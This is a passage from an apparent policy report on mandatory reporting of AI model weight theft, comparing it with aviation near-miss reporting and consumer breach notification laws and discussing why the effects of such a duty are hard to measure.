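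Anonymous reporting is much easier to arrange in aviation, which has hundreds of thousands of pilots, than among a dozen AI developers. A leaked report on stolen model weights could also teach other thieves, a risk airlines don't face.

An aviation-style reporting system would suit weaknesses and near misses better than confirmed thefts. An engineer who found that 300 people could read a weight file that only 12 needed could report it without first persuading the company's lawyers. The waiver would also have to protect engineers from their employers, because the FAA's promise binds only the FAA, and an AI engineer would worry more about the employer. An agency with no power to fine could collect these reports, while another enforced the mandatory duty. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, has the technical staff to collect them.

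### How weight theft differs from a consumer data breach

Most of the research covers laws meant to warn customers or inform investors. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, argues that the purpose of a report should determine its deadline and contents, and that governments often don't know what they want the information for. A notice to customers has to include what the thief took from each of them, while a notice to investors has to include how much the loss matters to the company. A notice about stolen weights has to help an official preserve evidence and warn others, so a low rate of identity theft or stable share prices would be weak evidence that it had worked.

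Criminals who steal card numbers want money quickly, and their millions of small frauds lead to complaints that researchers can count. Researchers would have no such complaints to count if an intelligence service quietly used a stolen model.

Weight thefts are too rare for the usual statistical methods to show whether a reporting duty reduces them. Romanosky and colleagues needed several years of identity theft complaints from every state to detect a reduction of about 6 percent from breach disclosure laws. Even if there were ten weight thefts in five years, which is a deliberately high guess, a 6 percent reduction would prevent 0.6 of a theft, and no comparison among a dozen companies could distinguish that from chance. Officials could still measure how late and how complete the reports were, as GAO did for defense contractors.
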